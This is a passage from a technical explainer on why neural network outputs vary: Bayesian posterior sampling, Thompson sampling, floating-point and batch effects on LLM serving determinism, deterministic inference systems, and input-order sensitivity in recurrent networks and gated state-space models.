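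| Monte Carlo dropout | Neurons to switch off in each forward pass | Yes, unless the program reuses its seed |
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights and order of the training data | No |

Reusing saved draws makes predictions repeatable, but a second team that runs the same chain with another seed will save different draws and may get different predictions.

Some large models perturb their parameters while predicting. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe FGN, a Google DeepMind system that produces a set of 56 forecasts, each covering 15 days. They trained four networks of about 180 million parameters each, and each network makes 14 of the forecasts. At every six-hour step of a forecast, the program draws 32 random numbers that alter the network's calculation throughout, which amounts to drawing new parameters. The differences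 between the four networks represent uncertainty about the model, as in a deep ensemble, while the 32 numbers represent uncertainty about the weather itself, such as details the observations missed. The whole set is more useful than a single forecast because people who prepare for storms need to know about the unlikely ones too.

### When the number of draws changes the decision

Suppose a hospital uses a network to estimate the probability that a scan shows a tumour, and calls the patient back if the estimate is above 0.5. For one patient the exact posterior average is 0.52, so the hospital should call. Nobody can compute the exact average, so the program averages S independent draws instead. Single draws vary around 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the average of S draws has a standard deviation of 0.2/√S, known as the standard error.

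| Draws | Standard error | Chance of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.063 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 0.1% |

With 10 draws, two runs on the same scan lead to different decisions 47% of the time because this patient's average is so close to the threshold. If the exact average were 0.70, 10 draws would give the wrong decision only about 0.1% of the time. An average of 0.51 would need four times as many draws as an average of 0.52 for the same reliability. The hospital could fix the seed so that every run gives the same decision, but there is a 38% chance that this decision would be wrong.

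Successive draws from a Markov chain resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent draws. If 1,000 draws from a chain are equivalent to only 100 independent draws, the decision is wrong 16% of the time.

More draws reduce the standard error but not the standard deviation of 0.2, which measures how much the plausible models' predictions for this patient vary. Reducing the standard deviation takes more training data or a stronger prior. A hospital that used 1,000 draws would get nearly the same answer every time but should still treat the case as uncertain.

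### Acting on a single draw

In some problems, developers want the decision to vary. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one setting from the posterior and acts as if it were true. According to *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014), researchers largely ignored the method for decades before companies including Microsoft and LinkedIn adopted it. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), by Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, explains that the method balances doing well now against learning what will help later.

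*Ballad* (2026) uses Thompson sampling to choose between language models during an automated search for better problem-solving rules. For each model, the program keeps a posterior distribution over the average quality of its work. In every round, it takes one draw from each posterior, runs the model with the largest draw, and updates that model's posterior with the results.

Suppose model A has an estimated quality of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and model B, which the program has hardly tried, has 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A program that always used the model with the higher average would never run B again, even though B may well be better. Under Thompson sampling, B gets the larger draw 31% of the time. If B's estimate is still 0.55 after many trials but its standard deviation has fallen to 0.02, this happens only 4% of the time. The program's choices therefore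 vary less as it learns more about the models.

Recent work applies the idea to language models without sampling all their parameters. In *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025) gradually retrain a model so that its probability of proposing a candidate matches the probability that the candidate is the best one. They tested this on searches for quantum circuits and heat-stable proteins. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose "posterior" is a written summary of what is known about its surroundings and what is still uncertain. The agent draws one possible version of those surroundings from the summary and plans as if that version were correct. This gives up statistical rigour, but the agent still explored efficiently in experiments.

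Thompson sampling is useful when the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly and each result informs the next decision. The hospital has little reason to use it, since a single draw would give the patient the wrong decision 46% of the time.

### Disagreement as a warning

An average of 0.5 can arise in two ways. If ten draws all give about 0.5, the input is ambiguous under each of these plausible models. If five draws give 0.99 and five give 0.01, each prediction is almost certain, but the training data didn't determine which is right. An ordinary network has only one setting of its parameters, so in the second case it might output 0.99 with no sign that an equally good network would have output 0.01.

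The main argument that Bayesian sampling makes models more predictable, even though it adds randomness, is that disagreement between draws shows developers where the model is likely to be wrong. They can then pass those inputs to a person. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a post office that sorts letters by machine and sends the doubtful ones to a human. They also trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and asked for a prediction far outside the period of the data. With dropout switched off as usual, the network confidently predicted an absurd value. With Monte Carlo dropout, the value was still absurd, but the passes disagreed widely enough to show that it was unreliable.

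The warning is less reliable when the draws are inaccurate. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tried to find out what accurate draws look like, however much computation it took. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's AI chips, using networks that are small by today's standards. For an image-recognition network, they ran three chains and kept 240 draws from each. Each draw took 70,248 steps, and each step used all 40,960 training images, so the whole run needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. They meant this as a research tool, not a practical method.

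The average of the 720 draws was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks. On some images, the probability given to the correct label swung between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from one draw to another. An average of such overconfident models can still be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right.

Even this effort did not produce perfect draws. The three chains agreed closely on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for the test images, but some weights differed so much between chains that the chains were clearly sampling from different distributions. That may not matter much for predictions, because different weights can compute nearly the same function. But Sommer and Rügamer, who strongly favour sampling, accept that nobody can guarantee, within a realistic budget, that a chain has converged on a large network's posterior.

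A chain that hasn't converged can produce draws that are close together but wrong. Suppose the hospital's average of 0.52 comes from two equally probable groups of models, one giving a probability of 0.72 and the other 0.32. If a chain gets stuck in the second group, its draws will average about 0.32 and barely differ, and taking 1,000 draws instead of 10 won't correct the error. Starting several chains from different places can reveal the problem, unless they all get stuck in the same group.

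Choosing a prior is also difficult. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can write an informed prior for a network's weights, because people can't tell what a single weight does. Researchers usually assume that each weight is normally distributed around zero. This crude choice often works well on familiar data. In a test on film reviews, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues got accuracies of 86.3%, 86.6% and 86.9% with three kinds of prior.

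The prior matters much more on inputs unlike the training data. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) report that the Bayesian average classified 44% of heavily pixelated images correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary network, although the Bayesian average had done better on clean images. They explain the failure using handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to it don't affect how well the network fits the training data, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each draw gives these weights random values from the prior. If noise later lights up 100 corner pixels at a brightness of 1, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, the pixels together add a random number with a standard deviation of 1 to a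 neuron's total. Ordinary training pushes unused weights towards zero, so the noise has little effect. A prior that kept such weights small made the Bayesian networks more robust.

A warning would be most valuable for unfamiliar inputs, and the evidence on them is mixed. The draws from the 2021 experiment were slightly better than an ensemble at recognizing that an image came from a different collection. So a Bayesian network may be able to flag an unfamiliar input even when it is worse than an ordinary network at classifying one.

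### Bayesian methods for language models

Sommer and Rügamer argue that obtaining draws has become faster, and now takes roughly as long as the ordinary training that precedes it. Prediction is the bottleneck, because averaging 1,000 draws takes 1,000 forward passes where an ordinary model needs one. A language model would need 1,000 passes for every token. Most of the networks that researchers sample have only millions of parameters.

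For larger models, researchers usually leave the original weights alone and apply Bayesian methods to a small addition. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weights and learns corrections to some of its matrices, building each correction from two thinner matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, but the two thin matrices for a rank-8 correction have only 65,536 in total.

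Even that can be too many parameters for Bayesian methods. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports that treating the whole addition as uncertain takes a lot of computation, and models only the uncertainty about which of its components to use. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Samplawski, Cobb and Acharya (2025) used only about 1,000 extra parameters, which let them work with a model four times as large as earlier Bayesian language models.

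Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, tested their version on models with 7 billion to 30 billion parameters. Training took about 1.2 times as long as ordinary LoRA. Answering took 1.5 times as long with 2 draws and 2.8 times as long with 4. Developers can also merge the average of the posterior into the model. Its predictions are then as fast and as repeatable as an ordinary model's, but there are no longer separate draws that can disagree.

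Calibration was measured by the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Temperature scaling, an alternative that takes little compute, chooses the temperature that best matches the model's confidence to its accuracy on held-out examples. The first three rows below are standard question sets. For the last two, the model was trained on elementary science questions and tested on other subjects.

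| Test | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Bayesian-LoRA, 4 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | 30.8 | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Law | 35.2 | 22.7 | 16.5 |
| Engineering | 38.4 | 16.1 | 20.4 |

On WinoGrande-S, the ordinary model was right 68% of the time, so a gap of 30.8 points between its confidence and its accuracy means it was nearly certain of almost every answer. Bayesian-LoRA was much better calibrated than ordinary LoRA on all five tests, but temperature scaling did better on two of them without drawing extra samples. The results are therefore clearer evidence for calibrating a model by some method than for sampling its parameters.

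In *BaLoRA*, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) predicted an electronic property of porous materials, and their uncertainty estimates tracked the actual errors better than those of a LoRA ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer cite an experiment that sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3. Sampling raised the model's score for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but made its predictions on English slightly worse.

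Most of these tests have answers that are either right or wrong. Sommer and Rügamer say the benefit for open-ended writing is still unclear, because a model may accurately identify which continuations are plausible and still have many good ones to choose from.

Disagreement also can't detect an error that every draw shares. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split a model's avoidable loss into disagreement between ensemble members and error that the members share. Suppose the members have an average loss 0.30 above the lowest achievable level, and their pooled prediction has a loss 0.24 above it. Disagreement accounts for the difference of 0.06, or a fifth of the avoidable loss. The other four fifths is shared error, which pooling can't remove. In the model families they studied, shared error shrank faster than disagreement as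 models grew, so disagreement should reveal a larger fraction of the uncertainty in ensembles of larger models. How much larger depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest achievable loss.

This works best when the members have trained separately from the start, which is too expensive for most developers. In experiments on small models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that members sharing the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement that independent ones would show. Pairs of LoRA additions disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as fully retrained copies that split off at the same late point. The methods cheap enough for large language models therefore tend to miss errors in the shared base model. If the base model has learned a false fact, ten draws of a LoRA addition may all repeat it, and their agreement would look like a reason for confidence.

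## Different answers with random choice switched off

A model often gives different answers to the same request even under greedy decoding, where it always picks the most likely next token. Small differences in rounding can change which token it picks when the top two are almost tied.

### Why grouping changes a sum

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because the computer rounds after each addition, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), a property called non-associativity.

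Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format so coarse that the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show what happens when a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format:

- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 becomes 0.0043 + 1, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 becomes 1 + 0.0027, which rounds down to 1.

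In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result. Extra precision reduces such differences but doesn't eliminate them. Horace He's September 2025 essay for Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, lists eight numbers that add up to exactly zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders on an ordinary computer gave 102 different totals, all tiny.

### From a busy server to a different word

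The chips that run large models (GPUs) have many cores that work in parallel, so a server processes requests from many users together, in a batch. Each forward pass contains a huge number of long sums, and the batch size affects how the server's software divides them up. Suppose one sum has 4,096 terms. A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy, so a single core adds all 4,096 terms from start to finish. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split the sum into four runs of 1,024 terms and then add the four partial totals. Grouping the same terms differently can slightly change the total.

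These small errors pass through the remaining layers and shift the logits a little. Usually the same token remains the most likely, but Yuan and colleagues give an example in which it didn't. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model therefore chose different words in the two runs, and the outputs diverged from there.

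The forward pass of a language model typically doesn't add up results from the chip's cores in the order they arrive, though some GPU programs do. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, therefore rejects the more common explanation, that answers vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. In the essay's test, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got results that matched to the last bit. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the forward pass doesn't use such additions. Yuan and colleagues had blamed the scheduling of parallel work, in a passage that the essay quotes and disputes. Their measurements still stand, because they compared different batch sizes and hardware, which change the grouping under either explanation.

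If someone sent a server the same requests again in the same batches, it would return the same answers. But a user controls only one of those requests and can't see the others, so the number of other people using the service at that moment acts like a random input.

The essay measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba. The model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, writing 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later differences produced the rest of the 80 versions.

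The fix was to rewrite the kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out each operation, so that they add up the terms for a given request in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### Which tokens are at risk

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models with 8 billion to 12 billion parameters and compared the probabilities they assigned to possible next tokens. They ran each test prompt 50 times on a single GPU, alongside other prompts. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 barely changed. The pattern was similar on three NVIDIA chips and one Huawei chip, and across four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

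The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the pattern comes from softmax. When two tokens compete, a small change in the gap between their logits changes the leader's probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. If rounding shifts the gap by 0.05, a probability of 0.50 moves by about 0.0125, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only about 0.0005. Rounding is therefore unlikely to change the output of a model that is nearly certain of each token.

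Rounding can change a sampled answer even when the seed is recorded and reused. In the cat example, "mat" has a probability of 0.665, so a random number of 0.667 selects "sofa". If rounding raises the probability of "mat" to 0.670, the same seed gives "mat". For someone who draws new random numbers each time, a shift of half a percentage point makes little difference to the odds.

Flips of this kind are rare per token, but most of the difference between two answers comes after the first flip. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, first one at a time and then under a load of six requests per second. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

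Longer answers are more likely to diverge between runs. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, an answer of 500 tokens has a 39% chance of diverging, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is almost certain to. This particularly affects reasoning models, because their written working can be very long.

### Effects on scores and lengths

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones under greedy decoding. They ran each model in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation across those setups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

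| Model | Accuracy in BF16 | Accuracy in FP32 | Answer length in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 0 | 119 tokens |

The paper's headline figures of up to 9% variation in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in length come from these results. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and a spread of 9.2 points is nearly three problems. On MATH500, a much larger test, the spread in accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models. Even so, if a researcher reports a gain of a few points on AIME'24 from one greedy run, the gain may be due only to a change in batch size.

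One remedy is to do all the arithmetic in FP32. For the first model in the table, more than 90% of the MATH500 answers diverged across setups in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32. Full FP32 doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast. It stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. This needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%. The order of additions still changes with the batch, but the errors are so small that they seldom change the outcome of a near-tie.

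They also recommend sampling at random many times and reporting the average with error bars. Averaging 64 sampled runs cut the first model's spread across six setups to 0.4 points on AIME'24. So the average of enough random runs can be steadier than the score from a single, supposedly deterministic run.

It isn't clear whether larger batches increase or reduce the variation. Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more as batches grew, and Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. But their experiments measured different things. Fu's team used one GPU and changed the other prompts in the batch, while Yuan's team compared runs on two and four GPUs at each batch size.

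Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, isolated the effect of traffic by giving two models the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at three traffic levels. With standard software, Qwen3-30B-A3B's solution text changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the counts were 484 and 16. Each model's overall accuracy stayed within about a third of a percentage point, because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

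Average scores can also hide changes in the answers of diffusion language models, which start from a text of blanks and fill in many tokens at each step rather than writing from left to right. *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model called LLaDA was asked what weather to expect where winds blow from the ocean to the shore. It chose "frequent hurricanes" in an 8-bit format and "cold temperatures" in two 16-bit formats. Both answers were wrong, since the correct one was heavier rainfall, so the model's score was the same in all three formats.

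Fang and colleagues also report standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 for individual questions. These mostly reflect the mix of right and wrong answers rather than instability, because the team calculates them across the questions in a test, under a fixed setup. If a model gets 73.5% of questions right, its scores, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, have a standard deviation of √(0.735 × 0.265), or 0.44, even if every rerun is identical. The reported figure at that accuracy is also 0.44. Some of the factors the team varied, such as the number of diffusion steps, are deliberate changes to the calculation rather than accidents of rounding. The changed answers to individual questions are better evidence of instability.

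### Rounding errors inside the network

To see how tiny errors grow, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, nudged the numbers that represent a prompt at the input of a transformer and measured the change just before the logits. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in FP32, and describe three regimes:

- **Constant:** the nudge is so small that rounding erases it, and the output stays the same to the last bit.
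- **Chaotic:** the nudge survives and rounding errors dominate, so the size of the change has little to do with the direction of the nudge.
- **Signal-dominated:** the nudge is large enough for the network's real response to it to outweigh the rounding errors.

The researchers increased a nudge in very small steps and divided the change in the output at each step by the size of the step. The median ratio was zero for both models, but the means ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. This happens when most steps leave the output unchanged and a few make it jump. Suppose each step is 10^−12, and 99 steps out of 100 change nothing while the other changes the output by 0.0001. The ratio for that step is 100 million, so the mean is 1 million and the median is zero.

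The very large averages therefore come largely from dividing by a very small number. In three of the four combinations of model and question set, the largest total movement in the output was between 0.0001 and 0.0004, and the average gap between the top two logits stayed the same to four decimal places. In the fourth, the movement reached 0.015, but the gap remained about 0.5. Ordinary prompts were therefore far from producing a different next token.

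To study flips, the researchers had to construct a near-tie, so they altered the input for "The capital of France is" until two tokens had almost equal logits. They then shifted it across a fine grid, by at most 10^−8 in either direction, and recorded which token won at each point. The winner differed in 15% to 16% of pairs of neighbouring points, and the grid split into roughly 800 separate regions. A single straight boundary across a grid of that size would separate fewer than 1% of the pairs. So once two tokens are this close, the winner is practically impossible to predict without running the exact calculation. The experiment can't show how often real prompts produce such ties, and the nudges were artificial rather than caused by a changing batch.

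Islam and colleagues suspect that rounding explains a significant share of the failures in systems where several AI agents work together, but they didn't test any such systems. They also found the same regimes in BF16 and in a 64-bit format, at different scales, and conclude that extra precision doesn't eliminate the chaos. This is compatible with the success of FP32 in Yuan's experiments, because FP32 stores 16 more binary digits than BF16. Each rounding error is therefore about 65,000 times smaller, so rounding decides between far fewer pairs of tokens.

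### Deterministic serving in late 2026

People who run their own models can now ask for repeatable answers. The serving program vLLM has a switch for this, described in its *Batch Invariance*, which also covers sampling with a fixed seed. The feature is still in beta, but the developers have validated it on dozens of models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Llama 3. SGLang, a rival program, adopted several of Thinking Machines Lab's kernels in September 2025, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

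Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in one piece or several, or reuse work saved from an earlier request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines deterministic inference more strictly. With the same model, setup, prompt and state of the random generator, the logits must match to the last bit at every position, whatever else the server is doing. In the paper's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. SGLang's mode passed with one type of attention kernel, but with another it matched only 3 times out of 384 when text the model had written token by token was fed back in as a prompt. On Google's Gemma3-4B, which isn't on vLLM's list of validated models, both programs had mismatches in every category. A mismatch in the last bit may not change any words, but it still breaks the guarantee of deterministic inference.

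Qin's team built its own server, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that its scheduling and saved work can't affect the logits. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. So far it runs on only one GPU and is slower than the standard versions of vLLM and SGLang.

The main drawback of repeatability is lower speed, because fixing the order of additions rules out some of the fastest ways of using the chip. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to that version's attention kernel. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant kernels can cut a server's throughput by up to 74%, and uses padding to make batches uniform instead. Gond and colleagues found that when one request in a batch of 11 required a repeatable answer, SGLang's output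 fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

| Method | How it makes answers repeatable | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | The same order of additions at every batch size | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| Modes built into vLLM and SGLang | One conservative kernel for each operation | 1.67 to 10.3 times the usual time per token |
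| LLM-42 | Writes at full speed, then rechecks tokens in fixed-size groups and redoes any that differ | Grows with the share of requests that need it |
| Detent | Keeps fast kernels but settles the choice between them in advance | 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token |

The second and fourth rows come from Xin and colleagues, who built Detent. Their highest figures for the older modes include measurements from servers so overloaded that the queue kept growing. In two comparisons where each system could handle its load, the older modes still took at least twice as long as Detent. But Detent's speed depends on tuning it for the expected traffic. With settings tuned for a different kind of traffic, one model took more than four times as long.

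Developers have a strong reason to eliminate these differences when they train models by reinforcement learning. One program usually writes the model's attempts and another calculates how to update the weights, on the assumption that both assign the same probabilities to each token, but rounding can make those probabilities differ. In a test by Xin and colleagues, a small model's average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 between steps 299 and 500 with standard software. When the two programs' results matched to the last bit, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.84. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse, though a statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented it.

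### What deterministic serving can't fix

The guarantee of identical answers covers only one setup. A different GPU or a new version of the software may add numbers in a different order. Qin and colleagues do not guarantee identical answers across number formats, compilers or types of chip, and Xin and colleagues do not guarantee them when the number of GPUs sharing the model changes. Someone who wants to reproduce an answer two years later would have to preserve the whole system as well as the model and the prompt.

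**Updated models.** An updated model has new weights, which produce new logits and can change any answer. A user of an online service may not be able to tell whether an unexpected answer comes from an updated model or from rounding differences caused by server load. Deterministic serving would remove those rounding differences, but only the company that runs the servers can switch it on.

Batch-invariant kernels guarantee the same output only for exactly the same input. The model may still answer "Tell me about Feynman" differently from "Tell me about Richard Feynman".

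A repeated answer can still be wrong, and deterministic serving can hide a near-tie between two answers. A standard server may sometimes give one and sometimes the other, which shows that the model assigns them similar probabilities. A deterministic server gives the same one every time, and a user who sees it 1,000 times in a row may think the other answer was unlikely. Fu and colleagues suggest looking at the token probabilities from a single run, which show a near-tie even if the answer never changes.

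## Why input order matters in recurrent networks

Even with deterministic serving, a list in a new order is a new input and may get a different answer. The effect of order is easiest to see in a recurrent network, whose hidden state is its only memory of earlier items. In the smallest case the hidden state is a single number, h, which changes by the rule

h(t) = tanh(w × h(t−1) + u × x(t))

Here x(t) is the item that arrives at step t, and h(t−1) is the memory just before it arrives. The parameter w sets how much of the old memory carries over, and u sets how strongly the new item counts. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

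Suppose w is 0.5, u is 1 and the memory starts at 0. Each item is a restaurant review, coded as 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad.

| Order of reviews | Memory after one review | Memory after both |
|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | tanh(1) = 0.76 | tanh(0.38 − 1) = −0.55 |
| Bad, then good | tanh(−1) = −0.76 | tanh(−0.38 + 1) = 0.55 |

The same two reviews lead to opposite verdicts. The calculation involves no randomness, and each order gives the same result every time.

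Older reviews also fade quickly. With w at 0.5, the gap between two memories at least halves whenever both receive the same item. If two long lists differ only in their first review, the memories are 1.52 apart after that review and less than 0.0015 apart ten reviews later. (With larger weights, a network can instead amplify small differences.)

### When order makes no difference

Input order has no effect if the updates commute, which means that processing any two items in either order, from any starting memory, gives the same result. Any reordering can be made by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, so if no such swap changes the result, no reordering does. A plain sum, h(t) = h(t−1) + x(t), and a running maximum both have this property. In the sum, for example, a good and a bad review add up to 0 in either order.

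The small network breaks this condition by halving the old memory and by applying tanh, and either alone would make the order matter. If it halved the old memory but didn't apply tanh, the two orders would give final values of −0.5 and 0.5. If it applied tanh but kept all of the old memory (w = 1), they would give −0.23 and 0.23.

Useful networks don't meet the condition because a memory that only adds is too limited for language. It can't drop an old topic when a new one begins. It also can't let one word change the effect of the next, so "the food was good, not bad" and "the food was bad, not good" produce the same sum.

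### A memory of fixed size

Order also matters because the network's hidden state stays the same size however long the text is. A long text contains more information than the state can hold, so the network discards some of it before processing a question that comes after the text.

*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a long article about Galileo and the question "When did Galileo move to Florence?" If the question comes first, the network needs to keep only one fact from the article. If the article comes first, any fact in it could be the answer, so the network would need to keep them all.

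The problem of finding the items that two lists have in common shows why order matters. A network that reads each list once has to remember the first list to check the second against it. Suppose one list has 4 items and the other has 768, each drawn from 1,024 possible items. Recording which items are in the short list takes 36 bits, while recording the long list takes about 826. A network that reads the short list first therefore needs far less memory, although the answer is the same in either order.

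### How gates control what stays

A gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that the network calculates at each step to control how much passes through. Gates became widespread with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997. In its standard modern form, each number in its memory, c, changes by the rule

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

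The forget gate, f(t), sets how much of the old value stays. The input gate, i(t), sets how much of a new candidate value, g(t), goes in. A third gate controls how much of the memory the rest of the network can use. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, 37% of a value remains after 100 steps, but at 0.9 only about 0.003% remains. The network learns from its training data when to open and close the gates.

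Selective state-space models, such as Mamba from 2023, use a similar rule. In simplified form, it is

s(t) = a(t) × s(t−1) + b(t) × x(t)

where a(t) controls what stays and b(t) controls what goes in. Older state-space models used fixed values for both, whereas a selective one calculates them from the current input. An LSTM's gates also depend on its previous hidden state, so the program has to work through a text one step at a time. Mamba's gates don't, which lets developers process all the positions of a training text in parallel.

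Gates help a network use a small memory better, but they don't remove the effect of order. Suppose a fact enters the memory with a value of 1, and a heading that announces a new topic sets a(t) to 0.1. The fact's value falls to 0.1 if the heading comes after it, but stays at 1 if the heading comes before it. In a network with many layers, the input to a higher layer already reflects earlier text, so a question at the start can influence which facts the gates let in, while a question at the end comes too late to do so.

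Many current models use a newer design called Gated DeltaNet. Raschka explains in *hybrid attention* that one of its gates controls how fast the memory decays and another controls how strongly a new value updates it. Each update moves the value already stored under the same label part of the way toward the new value. Suppose the memory starts at 0, nothing decays, and each update covers 80% of the difference. A text that gives a price as 10 and then as 20 leaves 17.6 in the memory, while the reverse order leaves 11.2.

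Researchers are still refining these gates. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing old content from writing new content. This change raised a purely recurrent model's average score on a set of language tests from 52.1 to 53.1.

### Two early experiments

*Order Matters* (Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur, 2015) collected evidence that input order affected how well recurrent networks learned, when these networks were still the standard way to process language. In one case, reversing the words of every English sentence before translation improved the result by 5.0 points on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. In another, a network had to find the outer boundary of a set of points, and sorting the points by angle beforehand raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. A sufficiently powerful network could in principle handle any order, so the paper attributes these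 gains to training, which finds good parameters more easily with some orders than with others.

Another experiment compared two ways of reading a set of random numbers that a network had to sort. One network read the numbers one at a time with an LSTM. The other stored each number separately and used attention to read all of them several times, so their order didn't affect what it retrieved. Both networks produced their answers with the same kind of component, and an answer counted as correct only if every number was in the right place.

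| Numbers to sort | LSTM reader | Order-invariant reader, 5 passes | Order-invariant reader, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 28% | 57% | 50% |
| 15 | 4% | 4% | 10% |

The order-invariant reader did much better than the LSTM reader on 10 numbers, though both usually failed on 15. Its extra passes over its stored entries may explain most of this gain, which may have little to do with ignoring order. Both networks kept an entry for each number and could look back at them while writing the answer. With no passes, the order-invariant reader sorted 10 numbers correctly 30% of the time, about as often as the LSTM reader, and a single pass raised this to 44%. The experiment also didn't measure how often the LSTM reader's answer changed when the same numbers arrived in a different order.

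Arora and colleagues tested order more directly in 2024 by training small recurrent networks to find the one item that two lists shared. They trained the networks on 240,000 examples with lists of 4 to 256 items and tested them on lists of up to 768. Each pair of lengths appeared in both orders. The networks were more accurate when the shorter list came first, and the difference tended to be larger in networks with smaller memories. A version that processed the whole input at once was less sensitive to order and did better than the ordinary version when the longer list came first.

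The way they generated the lists left a possible shortcut. They drew the two lists from separate halves of the vocabulary and copied one item from the first list into the second. A network could find that item without remembering the first list, by looking for the only item in the second list that came from the other half of the vocabulary. But this shortcut would work equally well for a short or a long first list, so the difference between the two orders suggests that the networks didn't rely on it completely.

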